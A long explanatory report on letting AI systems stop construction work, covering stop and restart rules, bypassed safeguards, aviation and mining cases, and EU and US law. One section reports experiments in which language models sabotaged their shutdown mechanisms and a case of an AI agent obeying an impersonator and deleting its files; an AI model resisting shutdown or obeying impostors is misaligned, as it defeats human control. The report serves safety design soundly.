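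Letting everyone stop the work invites some misuse. Perez describes how Washington's transit authority once did not advertise its escalator stop buttons because officials feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. The authority ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. The case for hiding a stop button is even weaker on a building site, where people have little reason to play with the controls.

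### Easy to stop, harder to restart

Designers of emergency stop buttons already treat stopping and restarting differently. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for these buttons, requires that a single human action be enough to stop the machine. The person pressing the button must not have to think about the consequences first, so the designer must ensure in advance that the stop creates no new danger. The stop must also override every other function in every mode of operation.

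Ending the stop takes more steps. The machine stays halted until someone deliberately resets the button, and the reset must not start the machine, only allow a separate start command. According to ISO, the machine's instructions must also tell people to inspect it before they reset the button. The safety-equipment maker Pilz explains in *When the emergency stop is operated on a machine* that even in a plant with a central control room, people may reset the stop only at the device where somebody triggered it. Someone standing there is more likely to see a colleague whose arm is still inside the machine.

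Stopping and restarting are treated differently because a mistaken restart can do more harm. In the example used earlier, needlessly stopping one machine costs $200, while a mistaken restart may crush someone.

The standard covers emergency stops that a person triggers by hand, so an automatic stop from a camera is not one. It also forbids designers to use the emergency stop button as a substitute for other safeguards, so the excavator needs both the button and the camera. But the contractor can apply the standard's rule about restarting to the camera's stops. Suppose the camera cuts the drive while the operator is holding the lever in reverse. If the drive came back as soon as the worker stepped clear, the excavator would lurch backwards. The machine should stay still until the operator has returned the lever to neutral and chosen to reverse again.

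Under the rule about overriding other functions, if a worker presses the emergency button, a camera that detects no one in the yard must not be able to cancel the stop. Likewise, any AI system on a hazardous site may order stops of its own but should not be able to cancel one that a person has called.

### Who may cancel a stop

Employers have four main options. They can let anyone present cancel a stop, reserve the decision for a named competent person, require two people to agree, or let nobody cancel it until the dangerous condition has cleared.

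The table applies these rules to the example camera, which stops one of the site's machines about 509 times a month, including 9.5 times for a real danger. Each real stop prevents $100,000 of expected harm unless someone wrongly cancels it. The delays and error rates are assumptions, chosen to show how the costs trade off.

| Who ends the stop | Cost of delay per stop | Real stops wrongly ended | Delay per month | Harm let through per month | Total |
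|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator, with a button | $50 | 10% | $25,000 | $95,000 | $120,000 |
| A supervisor who comes to look | $600 | 2% | $305,000 | $19,000 | $324,000 |
| The supervisor and a second person | $1,000 | 1% | $509,000 | $9,500 | $519,000 |
| Nobody, until the area is clear | $200 | 0% | $102,000 | $0 | $102,000 |

Sending a supervisor to every stopped excavator would cost about three times as much as waiting for the area to clear. The operator's button appears to cost only slightly more than waiting, but its cost depends heavily on how carefully the operator uses it. If the operator pressed it by habit and wrongly cancelled half of the real stops, the monthly total would rise to $500,000. The button costs less than waiting only if the operator wrongly cancels fewer than about 8% of real stops, a demanding standard for someone who sees some 50 false stops for every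 real one.

The mining machines must wait for the area to clear, and the European Union's machinery regulation takes a similar approach to guards. If a worker could reach a moving part before it stops, a lock must keep the guard closed until the risk of injury has passed.

If the machine waits for the area to clear, the sensor must detect when the danger has ended, and a camera may stop detecting a worker who is still there. If this happened in only 2% of real stops, the rule would lose its advantage over the fairly careful operator in the table. The contractor could combine the two by keeping the machine still until the camera reports a clear area and the operator has then looked and chosen to move. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.2% of real stops.

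A sensor fault causes the opposite problem. Mud on the lens could register as a person and keep the machine stopped indefinitely. The operator needs a way to move it, but the override could be limited to a slow crawl to a safe place with a warning sounding, much as federal rules let miners move a machine with a broken detection system out from under unsupported roof.

No sensor can show when a hazard such as a cracked trench wall has passed, because a person has to judge whether the new supports are strong enough. A named competent person is the natural choice to make that decision, as on offshore rigs, where only the person with ultimate work authority can let work resume. That person should be able to inspect the wall, understand what they see and refuse to restart work without being punished for the delay.

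Requiring a second person to agree to a release helps less than it seems to. Suppose a competent person would wrongly release one real stop in ten. If a second person were equally fallible but judged independently, both would wrongly release the same stop only 1% of the time. In practice they would look at the same wall and probably talk to each other. If half of each person's errors were shared, as in the earlier model of sensors that fail together, the rate would be about 5%. With $100,000 at stake in each real stop, the second opinion would then prevent about $4,750 of harm per real stop, or a little over $3,000 per stop on average if a third of the stops were false. That justifies asking an engineer who is already on site, but not idling the whole site for hours while one travels there. A second person from outside the crew who reports to a different manager would help more because the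 two people's errors would overlap less.

When the two people disagree, the work should stay stopped. Otherwise the rule amounts to letting either of them restart it.

### How aircraft systems overrule people

Aviation engineers have had to decide how far an automatic system may overrule skilled people who are also trying to avoid an accident, and they have given some systems much more power than others.

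Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that, if two aircraft are about to collide, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. On July 1, 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller on the ground told the passenger jet to descend, and moments later its own system told the crew to climb. They followed the controller and descended. The cargo crew also descended, as their system had told them to, and the planes collided, killing all 71 people on board. The International Civil Aviation Organization later stated explicitly that pilots must follow the system even when a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

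The rule makes sense even if controllers are usually right. The systems in the two aircraft coordinate their commands, which works only if both crews obey. A controller's radar picture also lags slightly behind events. A supervisor on the phone who cannot see the excavator is in a similar position to the controller, and should not be able to release the machine from a distance. But pilots still fly the aircraft themselves, so they can refuse a command that would send them into a mountain.

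The automatic ground-collision system on the American F-16 fighter compares the jet's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes over the controls, rolls the wings level, pulls up and hands control back to the pilot. It acts without permission because the pilot may have passed out in a hard turn. Its designers ranked avoiding harm and staying out of the pilot's way above preventing every possible crash, so it acts only at the last moment, when nearly any alert pilot would already have pulled up. The pilot can still override it.

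An excavator camera could stop the machine only when a worker comes within its stopping distance, plus a margin. Waiting this long would cause fewer false stops than triggering earlier, because many harmless encounters would already have ended. It would also leave less room for error, so each stop would prevent a smaller share of the harm. A contractor who expects crews to disconnect an irritating system might reasonably accept that tradeoff.

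Boeing's 737 MAX had software that pushed the nose down when a single sensor reported that it was too high. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, the sensor gave false readings. The pilots kept pulling the nose up, but the software pushed it down again each time, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The crews could cut the power to the motor that the software used, but that also removed their own electric control of the same part of the tail. The second crew cut the power and then could not move that part of the tail by hand at high speed.

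Boeing changed the software so that it compares two sensors, acts only once in each event and never pushes harder than the pilots can pull. A camera that can stop an excavator needs similar limits. It should not repeat a false stop every few seconds after the operator has dealt with it, and disconnecting the camera should not disable anything else the operator needs.

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX much faster than they released it. According to Perez, China grounded it on March 11, 2019, the day after the second crash, European regulators followed on March 12, and the American regulator on March 13, all before anyone had established the cause. The American regulator lifted its ban 20 months later, but required specific corrections to each aircraft before it could fly. It had treated the Boeing 787 similarly in 2013, after two battery incidents. Both orders let airlines fly the planes again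 once they had made the changes that removed the danger, without setting a date or requiring the accident investigation to finish first.

A contractor could set the same condition for a binding stop. Work in a cracked trench should resume only after a competent person has confirmed that the new supports are in place, even if the shift has ended or a camera no longer detects the crack.

### The methane monitors at Upper Big Branch

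Rules about who may cancel a stop achieve little if crews can disable the device that triggers it. On April 5, 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Investigators also learned how people at the mine had treated the monitors that cut a machine's power when methane builds up.

Gary May, a superintendent at the mine, admitted ordering an electrician to wire around the monitor on a continuous mining machine so that it could not stop the machine. The monitor was malfunctioning and kept shutting the machine down unnecessarily, according to GBH's *Massey Mine Boss Pleads Guilty As Feds Target Execs* (2012). May then ordered the crew to keep mining without it. He pleaded guilty to conspiring to obstruct federal mine safety enforcement. The conspiracy also included warning crews of inspections and having a safety record falsified. A judge sentenced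 him to 21 months in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Upper Big Branch Mine Superintendent Sentenced To Prison*.

The bridged monitor did not cause the disaster. May's crimes concerned other parts of the mine, and MSHA traced the explosion to poor ventilation, a build-up of coal dust, and a different machine with worn cutting bits and missing water sprays. But other miners described the same practice. The public broadcaster KPBS (2010) reported that one miner, who had worked there for 13 years, said he had seen people disable monitors this way 50 to 60 times. Another recalled hearing that inspectors allowed a machine to run for 24 hours without a working monitor if the parts were on order. Edward Clair, MSHA's former chief lawyer, said this was clearly not legal.

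The company, Massey Energy, gave a different account of one such incident. It said the crew had bypassed the monitor only to move the machine out from under unsupported roof to a safer place for repair, according to the public broadcaster GPB. That would have been a legitimate reason, but witnesses insisted that the machine went on cutting rock. Wiring around the monitor lets the machine both travel and cut. A built-in repair mode that let it travel but kept the cutting drum switched off would have met the legitimate need.

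Managers at the mine also punished people who stopped work for safety. MSHA found that a senior official had suspended a foreman who delayed production for an hour or two to correct hazards. When another foreman stopped work to fix the ventilation, someone overheard the president of the Massey subsidiary that ran the mine threatening to "get rid of every one of you" if the crew did not start producing coal. MSHA ran an anonymous hotline but received no complaint about conditions underground in about four years before the explosion. At a mine like this, a rule that only a named manager may cancel a stop would have given that power to the people most eager to cancel stops.

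### Defeated guards in German factories

Disabled safeguards are also common in places with no such history. For the German study *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 safety experts and examined about 200 machines. According to KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), they found that people had bypassed around 37% of the protective devices, temporarily or permanently, and that new machines were affected as well as old ones.

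The German accident insurers' research institute surveyed the problem again between 2020 and 2022. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports that the 839 respondents, mostly safety professionals, estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines. The change was temporary, for a particular task, on 17.2% of machines and permanent on the other 10%. Permanent changes also endanger people who don't know about them. The earlier study counted devices and this one counted machines, so comparing them cannot show whether the problem has shrunk. The later numbers are also estimates by people who volunteered at trade fairs, at seminars and online.

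People defeat safeguards mostly for practical reasons. When asked which tasks most often led to this, 63.3% of respondents named finding and clearing faults, 52.1% setting up the machine, and 51.1% repairs. Each of these tasks may require someone to watch the machine closely while it moves, which is impossible if a guard stops it whenever they come near. If the manufacturer provides no safe way to do the task, workers improvise their own method.

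People seem less likely to defeat safety devices that get in their way less. About 45% of respondents said that people often or permanently defeated movable guards, such as interlocked gates, but only 15% said so of devices such as light barriers, which stop a machine when someone crosses a beam. Like a light barrier, a camera doesn't have to be opened or closed, so people might defeat it less often than a gate, as long as it seldom stops the machine unnecessarily.

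Just over half of the respondents also knew of a case in which a superior was aware that someone had defeated a safeguard.

| | Managers tolerate defeated safeguards | Managers do not |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with defeated safeguards | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines with permanently defeated safeguards | 10.9% | 5.7% |

DGUV takes these differences as evidence of managers' influence. Awkward machines may explain some of the gap, since companies that have them would probably have both more defeated safeguards and more managers who tolerate them. Even where managers did not tolerate the practice, more than a fifth of machines had defeated safeguards, so strictness alone does not solve the problem. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) cites an estimate, which it attributes to the same survey, that defeated safeguards cause about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany, some of them fatal.

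### Bypasses that expire

People will sometimes have good reason to work without the camera, so the contractor should offer them an official way to do it. The European Union's machinery regulation requires that safeguards not be easy to bypass, but that they allow essential maintenance, if possible without being disabled. For an excavator, this could mean a repair mode in which the machine moves very slowly, and only while someone holds down a button.

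Where that is not enough, a bypass should last for a set time and leave a record. The example camera system prevents about $950,000 of harm a month on five machines. If each machine runs 220 hours a month, that is about $860 per machine per hour.

| How long the camera on one machine is off | Expected harm it would have prevented |
|---|---|
| 20 minutes, to clear a fault | About $290 |
| One ten-hour shift | About $8,600 |
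| A month, because nobody switched it back on | $190,000 |

A short bypass costs little more than a single false stop, so a contractor can grant one readily. The larger losses come from forgetting to end it. If the bypass ended automatically after 30 minutes, the expected loss could not exceed about $430 unless someone renewed it. The system should not come back on in the middle of a lift, so it could warn the operator when the time is nearly up and resume once the machine is standing still.

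Each entry in the record should name the person, the machine, the reason and whatever protects people while the camera is off, such as a signaller or a fence. A lamp on the excavator could show everyone nearby that the camera is off. The crew's own supervisor could approve a first bypass, but someone outside the crew should approve a renewal, because a second request suggests that the problem is with the equipment.

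The record also helps find faults. If crews bypass the same camera at dusk every day, a technician should repair it or replace it with another safeguard. At Upper Big Branch, a log with dozens of entries about malfunctioning monitors would have shown maintenance staff and inspectors that the monitors needed repair or replacement. Morgan Lewis likewise advises employers to record when and why they override or postpone AI alerts. If an employer makes a noisy system less sensitive without documenting the decision, it may appear after an accident that the employer chose not to know about hazards.

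Some people will still tape over the lens. A system that halts the machine when the picture goes dark would catch the crudest attempts. Asked what would do most to prevent tampering, 72.4% of respondents to the German survey chose intelligent safeguards, a category that includes cameras that can tell people from machinery and controls that detect when someone has defeated a device. Clear commitment from management came next, at 66.9%.

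### Does the supervisor really review the stop?

When a person can cancel a stop, the stop's value depends on whether that person examines the evidence. Two opposing influences can undermine that review.

Production pressure encourages supervisors to release the machine whatever the screen shows, and a long run of false stops makes this easier to justify. Perez notes that people sometimes override an automated system even when it is right, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion.

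Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, makes a supervisor defer to the system. Deferring to a stop order does little harm, because the excavator only stays halted longer than necessary. The danger is that a supervisor who trusts an all-clear will release the excavator without looking, even if the camera has missed somebody. A check by a second person helps only if it relies on something other than the system's output.

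*Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects*, Samsami's review of rules for AI in the construction industry, reports that people are less likely to check a machine's output when checking is hard work. It also cites evidence that putting a deliberate obstacle in the reviewer's way reduces excessive trust in the machine. For example, before restarting an excavator the system has stopped, a supervisor might have to enter how many people are standing near it. Someone who has looked can answer at once, and the system can compare the answer with its own count.

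Samsami argues that a company should not call human review effective until it has stated, in numbers, how much output its reviewers can handle and how much they will receive. By that standard, a contractor that claims "a supervisor reviews every stop" would also have to state that one supervisor can properly examine, say, 30 stops a shift, and that the system produces 23. If a new setting raised the number of stops to 114, the contractor could tell from the written limit, before any accident, that the review was no longer effective.

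The contractor can also measure the review directly. Someone could place a dummy in the danger zone, with the machine secured so that it cannot move, and record whether the operator or supervisor tries to release it. The tests should come at irregular times, because they are fair only if people do not know when to expect them. The table of rules above gave a limit of about 8% wrongly cancelled stops for the operator's button. If 36 such tests in a row produced no wrong release, the contractor could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below that limit. The contractor should use the results to improve screens or settings, not to punish people, since a supervisor who fears a trap will refuse to release anything.

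Response times are an easier way to check whether supervisors examine stops before ending them. A supervisor who ends every stop within three seconds cannot have examined many of them. If all supervisors do this, the system is probably issuing so many false stops that they no longer take them seriously.

Many policies assume that human review works without testing whether it does. Perez cites Ben Green's study of 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green concluded that people cannot perform this oversight, and that requiring it gives the algorithms legitimacy. Perez adds that the safest design is sometimes for the machine to stop itself before calling a person. On a building site, this gives a supervisor time to review the danger carefully while the excavator is standing still.

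### Switching the system off

An ordinary camera is simple to switch off. A key switch on the machine can disconnect the camera from the drive, and the site manager can control who has the key. The emergency stop buttons and any other interlocks must keep working when the camera is disconnected.

An AI agent that can send commands to several machines needs an off switch that works without its cooperation. Perez describes experiments in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models tasks to finish and then tried to shut them down. In over 100,000 trials, some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told to allow shutdown. Perez cautions that the situations were artificial and that models often suspect they are being tested. The experiments show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it would be at work.

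The override switch should be outside the model, because a model only produces output and a separate, conventional program turns that output into action. If someone cuts the connection between that program and the machines, the model can no longer move or stop anything. A plant that lets a model adjust its valves could fit a physical switch on that connection and test it as regularly as its other shutdown devices.

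An AI system can also obey the wrong person. Perez cites a case in which an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A site system that accepts spoken or written commands must therefore confirm who is giving them before it cancels a stop or disconnects itself. It can be less strict about a request to halt one machine, because a worker who sees danger has no time to log in.

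### Stops by people who mean harm

Someone may also trigger a stop out of malice or selfishness. The Gazette (2019) reported that passengers on the English railway Greater Anglia pulled the emergency alarm without good reason 219 times in 2018, causing about 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each time. Some had fallen asleep and missed their station. The railway threatened hoaxers with prosecution and a fine of up to £1,000, but left the alarm within everyone's reach. A building site can do the same, because a few malicious stops do far less harm than one worker who hesitates to press the button.

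An attacker who can disable the stop is more dangerous than one who can trigger it. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software, later named Triton, designed to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. Perez recounts that it was discovered only because it accidentally caused those controllers to shut the plant down. If it had worked as intended, the plant would have kept running normally without its last protection, and nobody would have known until an emergency.

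An AI stopping system gives attackers more ways in if it relies on a network, for example to receive updates or send pictures to a distant server. A flaw in the supplier's systems could also affect every site that uses them. The contractor can limit the damage by restricting which of the four powers people can use remotely. Nobody should be able to cancel a stop or switch the system off over the internet. Both should require someone at the machine, and the bypass should also require a physical key.

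Remote stops need limits too, because an intruder who could halt every crane and concrete pour at once could cause accidents as well as delay. A remote system could send a warning to any number of sites, but each site's supervisor would decide how to stop the work. The emergency buttons should run on separate wiring so that workers can still stop a machine if an intruder takes over everything connected to the network.

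## What does the law allow, and who answers for a wrong decision?

Neither European nor American law prohibits a contractor from letting an AI system stop work on its own site. The European Union mainly regulates the companies that design and sell such systems, through rules that take effect in stages until August 2028. The United States relies on the employer's general duty to keep workers safe and on lawsuits after an accident. Some Italian regions already go further and ban outdoor work themselves on afternoons when a computer forecast shows a high risk from heat.

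### Two routes to "high-risk" in Europe

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest obligations on systems it classes as high-risk. Their makers must manage risks, test accuracy, keep logs and design the systems for human oversight. An AI system that stops work can count as high-risk because it is part of a product or because it monitors workers.

The product route applies when the system is a safety component of a product that is covered by certain EU laws and needs an assessment by an independent body. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component in July. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that only improves convenience or performance does not qualify unless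 its failure would be dangerous.

This definition depends on the system's purpose, not on whether it can stop the machine. A camera that only sounds a buzzer in the excavator's cab has the same purpose as one that cuts the drive, so a supplier cannot avoid the category simply by having the system warn the operator instead of stopping the machine.

A site safety system that monitors workers can be high-risk under point 4(b) of the Act's Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Samsami explains that this point covers software that makes decisions affecting the terms of people's work, allocates tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits, or monitors and evaluates their performance and behaviour. Some listed systems can claim an exemption, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task, but a listed site safety system that builds profiles of individuals is always high-risk.

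A contractor can make a good case that a camera evaluates nobody if it detects a person behind the excavator without recording who it was. If the contractor links the detections to names and ranks workers by how often they stray too close, the system falls under point 4(b). Blurring faces therefore has a legal advantage and also makes workers less likely to resent the camera.

Some suppliers may also offer to detect whether the operator is tired. Since February 2025 the Act has banned systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Samsami considers it unresolved whether fatigue detection in a cab falls within this exception. But the Act's preamble classes fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion, and gives the example of systems that detect tired pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. A fatigue monitor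 is therefore probably lawful, though a system that tried to detect whether the operator was angry would need the safety exception.

Neither route reliably covers the systems with the widest scope. For example, software that reads sensors along a trench wall and can order everyone off the site is not part of a machine, and it monitors soil instead of workers. Annex III has an entry for critical infrastructure, but Samsami describes it as a closed list of digital infrastructure, road traffic and four utility supplies. Buildings, bridges and tunnels are not on the list. A camera that halts one excavator may thus face stricter rules than software that can close the whole site, although a mistaken site closure costs far more.

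### What changed for machines in July 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive on January 20, 2027. Until July, the maker of a high-risk excavator camera could expect to have to meet both that regulation and the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery to a different list in the AI Act, and most of the Act no longer applies to machinery directly. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by August 2, 2028.

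*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, gives vision systems that detect people as an example of what the change affects. It says the aim is to reorganise the obligations without removing them, and that the result will depend on what the Commission writes.

The move may leave out the duty in Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires a company that uses a high-risk system to assign trained people with the authority to oversee it. The Commission must carry over the Act's requirements for design, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, but not Article 26. Those requirements all fall on manufacturers. For a camera built into an excavator, the duty to assign people to oversee it would have to come from national workplace law.

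The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The regulation does not define that phrase, but it refers elsewhere to a machine's learning phase and to changes that its maker can foresee at the time of sale. This suggests that the phrase means models that keep changing in use.

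A camera whose model stays fixed would then belong to another category, protective devices that detect people. Makers of such devices may assess their own products if they follow official European standards that cover all the relevant requirements. EUROGIP reports that no such standards for AI exist yet under the Machinery Regulation, so makers of both kinds of camera would probably need an outside assessor for now. That assessor would face the problem described earlier, that nobody yet knows how to prove such a camera's failure rate.

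The European Union sets several requirements for the control systems of machines that could matter to a contractor:

- A self-evolving machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible to correct such a machine at any time.
- Such a machine must be able to record how its safety software reached its decisions, and the records must last a year.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create danger.

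The last requirement applies to every machine and is relevant to the earlier problem of a manager telling a technician to make the camera less sensitive. The manufacturer must set the safety function's limits in its risk assessment, and the design must prevent dangerous changes beyond them. The records are of limited use because the regulation provides for them only so that authorities can check whether the machine complies. An injured worker may sue more than a year later, so the contractor should agree separately with the supplier to preserve data after any accident.

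The regulation also treats anyone who builds a machine or safety component for their own use, including a contractor, as its manufacturer. A contractor who alters a machine it has bought takes on the manufacturer's duties if the change is "substantial", broadly meaning that the original maker did not plan for it and that it creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require further protection. Wiring a camera to cut all power on an excavator used for lifting could qualify, because a load might drop. A stop that blocks only reverse travel is less likely to qualify.

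The table shows how the rules would apply to four systems on a European building site.

| System | Main rules | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Camera that stops an excavator and keeps learning after sale | Machinery Regulation, with compulsory outside assessment | January 20, 2027, with further AI requirements by August 2, 2028 |
| Camera that stops an excavator, with a fixed model | Machinery Regulation, with outside assessment unless official standards cover it | January 20, 2027, with further AI requirements if it counts as high-risk |
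| Software that scores named workers on safety | AI Act, as a high-risk system | December 2, 2027 |
| Trench sensors with software that can close the site | General workplace safety law, and probably no high-risk rules | Already in force |

It is unclear whether the camera with a fixed model is high-risk. The test is whether the law requires an outside assessment, and the camera's maker may sometimes be able to choose whether to get one.

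Under the Digital Omnibus, a supplier that lawfully sells one unit of a worker-monitoring system before December 2, 2027 may keep selling identical units without meeting the new high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A contractor could therefore buy a system in 2029 that never had to meet them. Before relying on a claim that a system "complies with the AI Act", a buyer should ask when the supplier first sold that model and what has changed since.

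The Machinery Regulation also excludes mobile offshore units and the winding gear that hoists people and material in mine shafts. Other rules would have to cover an AI system that stops equipment on a mobile drilling rig in European waters.

### A stop button for the AI

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state" (quoted in Perez).

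These provisions let people stop the AI but do not address whether the AI may stop people's work. They seem compatible with both provisional and binding stops. Article 14 does not require the machine's operator to be able to reverse the system's decision, but somebody must be able to. A site manager with the only key to release an excavator could meet this requirement. A stop that nobody can cancel until the area is clear is harder to reconcile with Article 14, but the contractor could add the slow repair mode described earlier so that an authorised person can always move the machine.

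The stop button raises a harder problem when the AI system's job is to stop other things. If a supervisor switches off the excavator's camera, the excavator could stay still or go on working unprotected. The software's safe state is simply to stop running, but the safe state that matters is the excavator's, which depends on what the machine is doing at the time.

The AI Act does not say in detail who coordinates a stop, what evidence to preserve or when operation may resume, and other laws seldom do. Perez surveyed 40 instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully covers these questions. A contractor has to write its own rules on them, and can borrow from the offshore and mining rules that already cover them.

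Perez also examined 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI. In about 80% of them nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, cases of physical harm usually lacked the technical means, while cases of economic and informational harm more often lacked the legal authority. Two language models classified the incidents from reports, so the exact share is uncertain. But the finding about physical harm fits the excavator, since the contractor already has the right to halt its own machine and lacks only a device that can do it in time.

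### The American employer's duty

Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, American employers must protect their employees from recognised hazards. The law firm Morgan Lewis, which advises supervisors to keep final authority over stops, says employers cannot delegate this duty to a technology supplier or an automated tool. If a camera fails to detect a worker, the employer cannot use the lack of an alarm as a defence.

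Few American rules address the technology. In an article on construction, the law firm Bracewell (2026) notes that OSHA has no standards for the robotics industry, so disputes will fall under existing safety rules, contracts, and negligence and product liability law. Perez adds that Congress has enacted no rules for stopping AI, and that state AI laws require reports, assessments or disclosures but give no one the power to interrupt a system.

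Some rules still limit AI indirectly, by requiring a qualified person to do the work. Samsami cites federal bridge inspections, in which a qualified team leader must be present and actively take part throughout. Under the model law for American engineering licences, an engineer in charge of work is likewise expected to be able to answer questions about the decisions made. These rules would restrict an AI system that declared a bridge sound much more than one that asked everyone to leave it, because stopping work does not require a professional judgement that the structure is safe. Offshore rules make a similar distinction between stopping work and restarting it.

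### Can the employer treat AI as advice only?

Morgan Lewis advises employers to treat AI systems as tools that support decisions. It recommends that company policy describe the systems' output as advisory, and that companies document safety decisions as human decisions, informed but not controlled by AI. The firm gives this advice because regulators and opposing lawyers will ask after an accident how the company used the system and whether a responsible person exercised judgement.

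The same article warns that this position is less safe than it sounds, because an advisory system creates a record of every warning that nobody acted on. If the software repeatedly flags an area for falls and the company adds no protection, an injured worker can argue that it knowingly tolerated a recognised hazard. In states that allow punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant, the firm says such claims can reach tens of millions of dollars. Lawyers may also ask for old risk scores and alert logs. If a company installs the system on its flagship projects but not on smaller sites, they may argue that it knowingly withheld protection from some workers.

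If the example camera only sounds a buzzer, and the share of alarms that operators answer is no larger than the share that are real, they would ignore about 6,000 alarms a year. About one of those would lead to an accident. The victim's lawyer could then show a jury thousands of unanswered warnings from the months before the accident.

The contractor could correctly reply that about 98% of the alarms were false, which helps to explain the operators' behaviour. But it would then have to explain why it relied on a safety measure that its own staff had learned to ignore, and what it did once it knew. The advisory label does not protect anyone by itself, but an employer that answered alarms well, or changed the system when people stopped answering, would be in a much better position.

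An automatic stop leaves no unanswered warnings of this kind, because the machine halts each time. It can be consistent with the advice that people should make the decisions, because Morgan Lewis also recommends that employers define in advance how serious an AI finding must be before it stops work. Whoever sets that threshold makes a human decision, just as regulators did when they chose the methane level at which a mining machine must lose power. The contractor can record who approved the threshold, what tests supported it, how many false stops they expected and when they will review it. This record is better evidence of human judgement than the initials of a supervisor who received 23 alarms that day.

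This works best for a narrow stop, where the same response suits nearly every case. Nobody can decide in advance how to stop every task on a site safely, so a contractor that lets software close the whole site would find it harder to show that anyone had considered the circumstances. The firm's advice is right for an all-clear of any scope. An employer should never record the lack of a camera alert as a decision that it was safe to work.

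An employer has little reason to withhold the power to stop work from the system for fear of being blamed when the system fails to use it, because the employer already controls the work and must already stop it when there is a recognised danger. Other companies, such as software suppliers, face more legal risk. A supplier that can halt or release machines from its own office takes on some control over the site, and a court may then ask why it did nothing. This gives the supplier a legal reason, as well as the security reasons given earlier, to leave those controls with the contractor.

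### A false stop and a missed hazard

The two kinds of mistake lead to different claims, by different people, for very different sums. Bracewell writes that the American Institute of Architects' standard contracts, which many American building projects use, have no provisions on liability for AI or autonomous equipment. Suppliers, by contrast, write their own terms carefully, and may exclude indirect losses, limit liability to the subscription fees paid and disclaim any warranty that the system suits safety-critical construction.

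Suppose the main contractor pays $1,000 a month for the excavator camera, and the supplier's liability is limited to one year's fees, or $12,000.

In the first case, the camera mistakes a shadow for a person and a software fault keeps the drive locked until the next morning. A subcontractor due to pour foundations loses $20,000 in wages and spoiled concrete. It has no contract with the supplier, so it would first ask the main contractor for more time and money. Whether it succeeds depends on clauses about site safety and working methods that were not written with AI in mind. If the main contractor has to pay, it can recover at most $12,000 from the supplier, and perhaps nothing if the contract excludes losses from delay.

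Routine false stops would use up the $12,000 limit even faster. At 500 a month and $200 each, they cost about $100,000 a month, so the limit would cover less than three working days. Arguing over each one in court would not be sensible. It would be better to lower the supplier's fee whenever the camera exceeds the maximum false-stop rate in the purchase contract, and to settle in advance who pays subcontractors for lost time.

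In the second case, the camera fails to recognise a subcontractor's pipe layer crouching behind the excavator at dusk, and the excavator kills him. OSHA could cite the companies responsible for his safety. In most states, workers' compensation law generally prevents a family from suing the worker's employer, so his family would probably sue the main contractor, the supplier and perhaps the excavator's manufacturer or the site's owner.

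Bracewell describes how the defendants might argue in a similar case, in which a self-driving hauler strikes a worker. The manufacturer says the contractor failed to keep people and vehicles apart, or to give the system an up-to-date site plan, and then relies on the limits in its contract. The excavator's contractor might answer that the supplier quoted one accuracy figure for all conditions, which hid the camera's weakness at dusk. That answer would help much less if the contractor had never tested the camera at dusk, or had noticed the weakness and carried on.

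If the death led to a $10 million award, the supplier's $12,000 would cover about 0.1% of it. The contract's limit binds only the companies that signed it, so the family could still sue the supplier directly. But a contractor that paid the family and then tried to recover the supplier's share could be left with almost the whole bill. From December 9, 2026, a new EU directive on product liability will cover software and bar manufacturers from using a contract to limit what they owe an injured person. The directive does not compensate subcontractors for delay.

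Much would depend on evidence that the contractor may not hold. Bracewell warns that the supplier often controls alert histories, software update records and sensor data, which may be lost unless someone acts to preserve them. It recommends contracts that require the parties to keep these records and cooperate after an accident. Ordinary insurance may not cover such an accident, because insurers did not write the usual policies for AI on building sites, and a supplier's promise to pay is worth little if the supplier is uninsured.

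The way a contract divides these losses also affects how the camera behaves. A supplier that answered only for missed hazards would make it stop at every shadow, since others would pay for the delay. One that answered only for false stops would make it too tolerant. Each party should answer for what it controls:

- The supplier should answer for the error rates it promised under stated conditions, and for changes it makes to the software.
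- The contractor should answer for where and when it uses the camera, how it sets and maintains it, and any bypass it allows.
- An operator or supervisor who leaves a stop in place in good faith should not have to pay for the delay.

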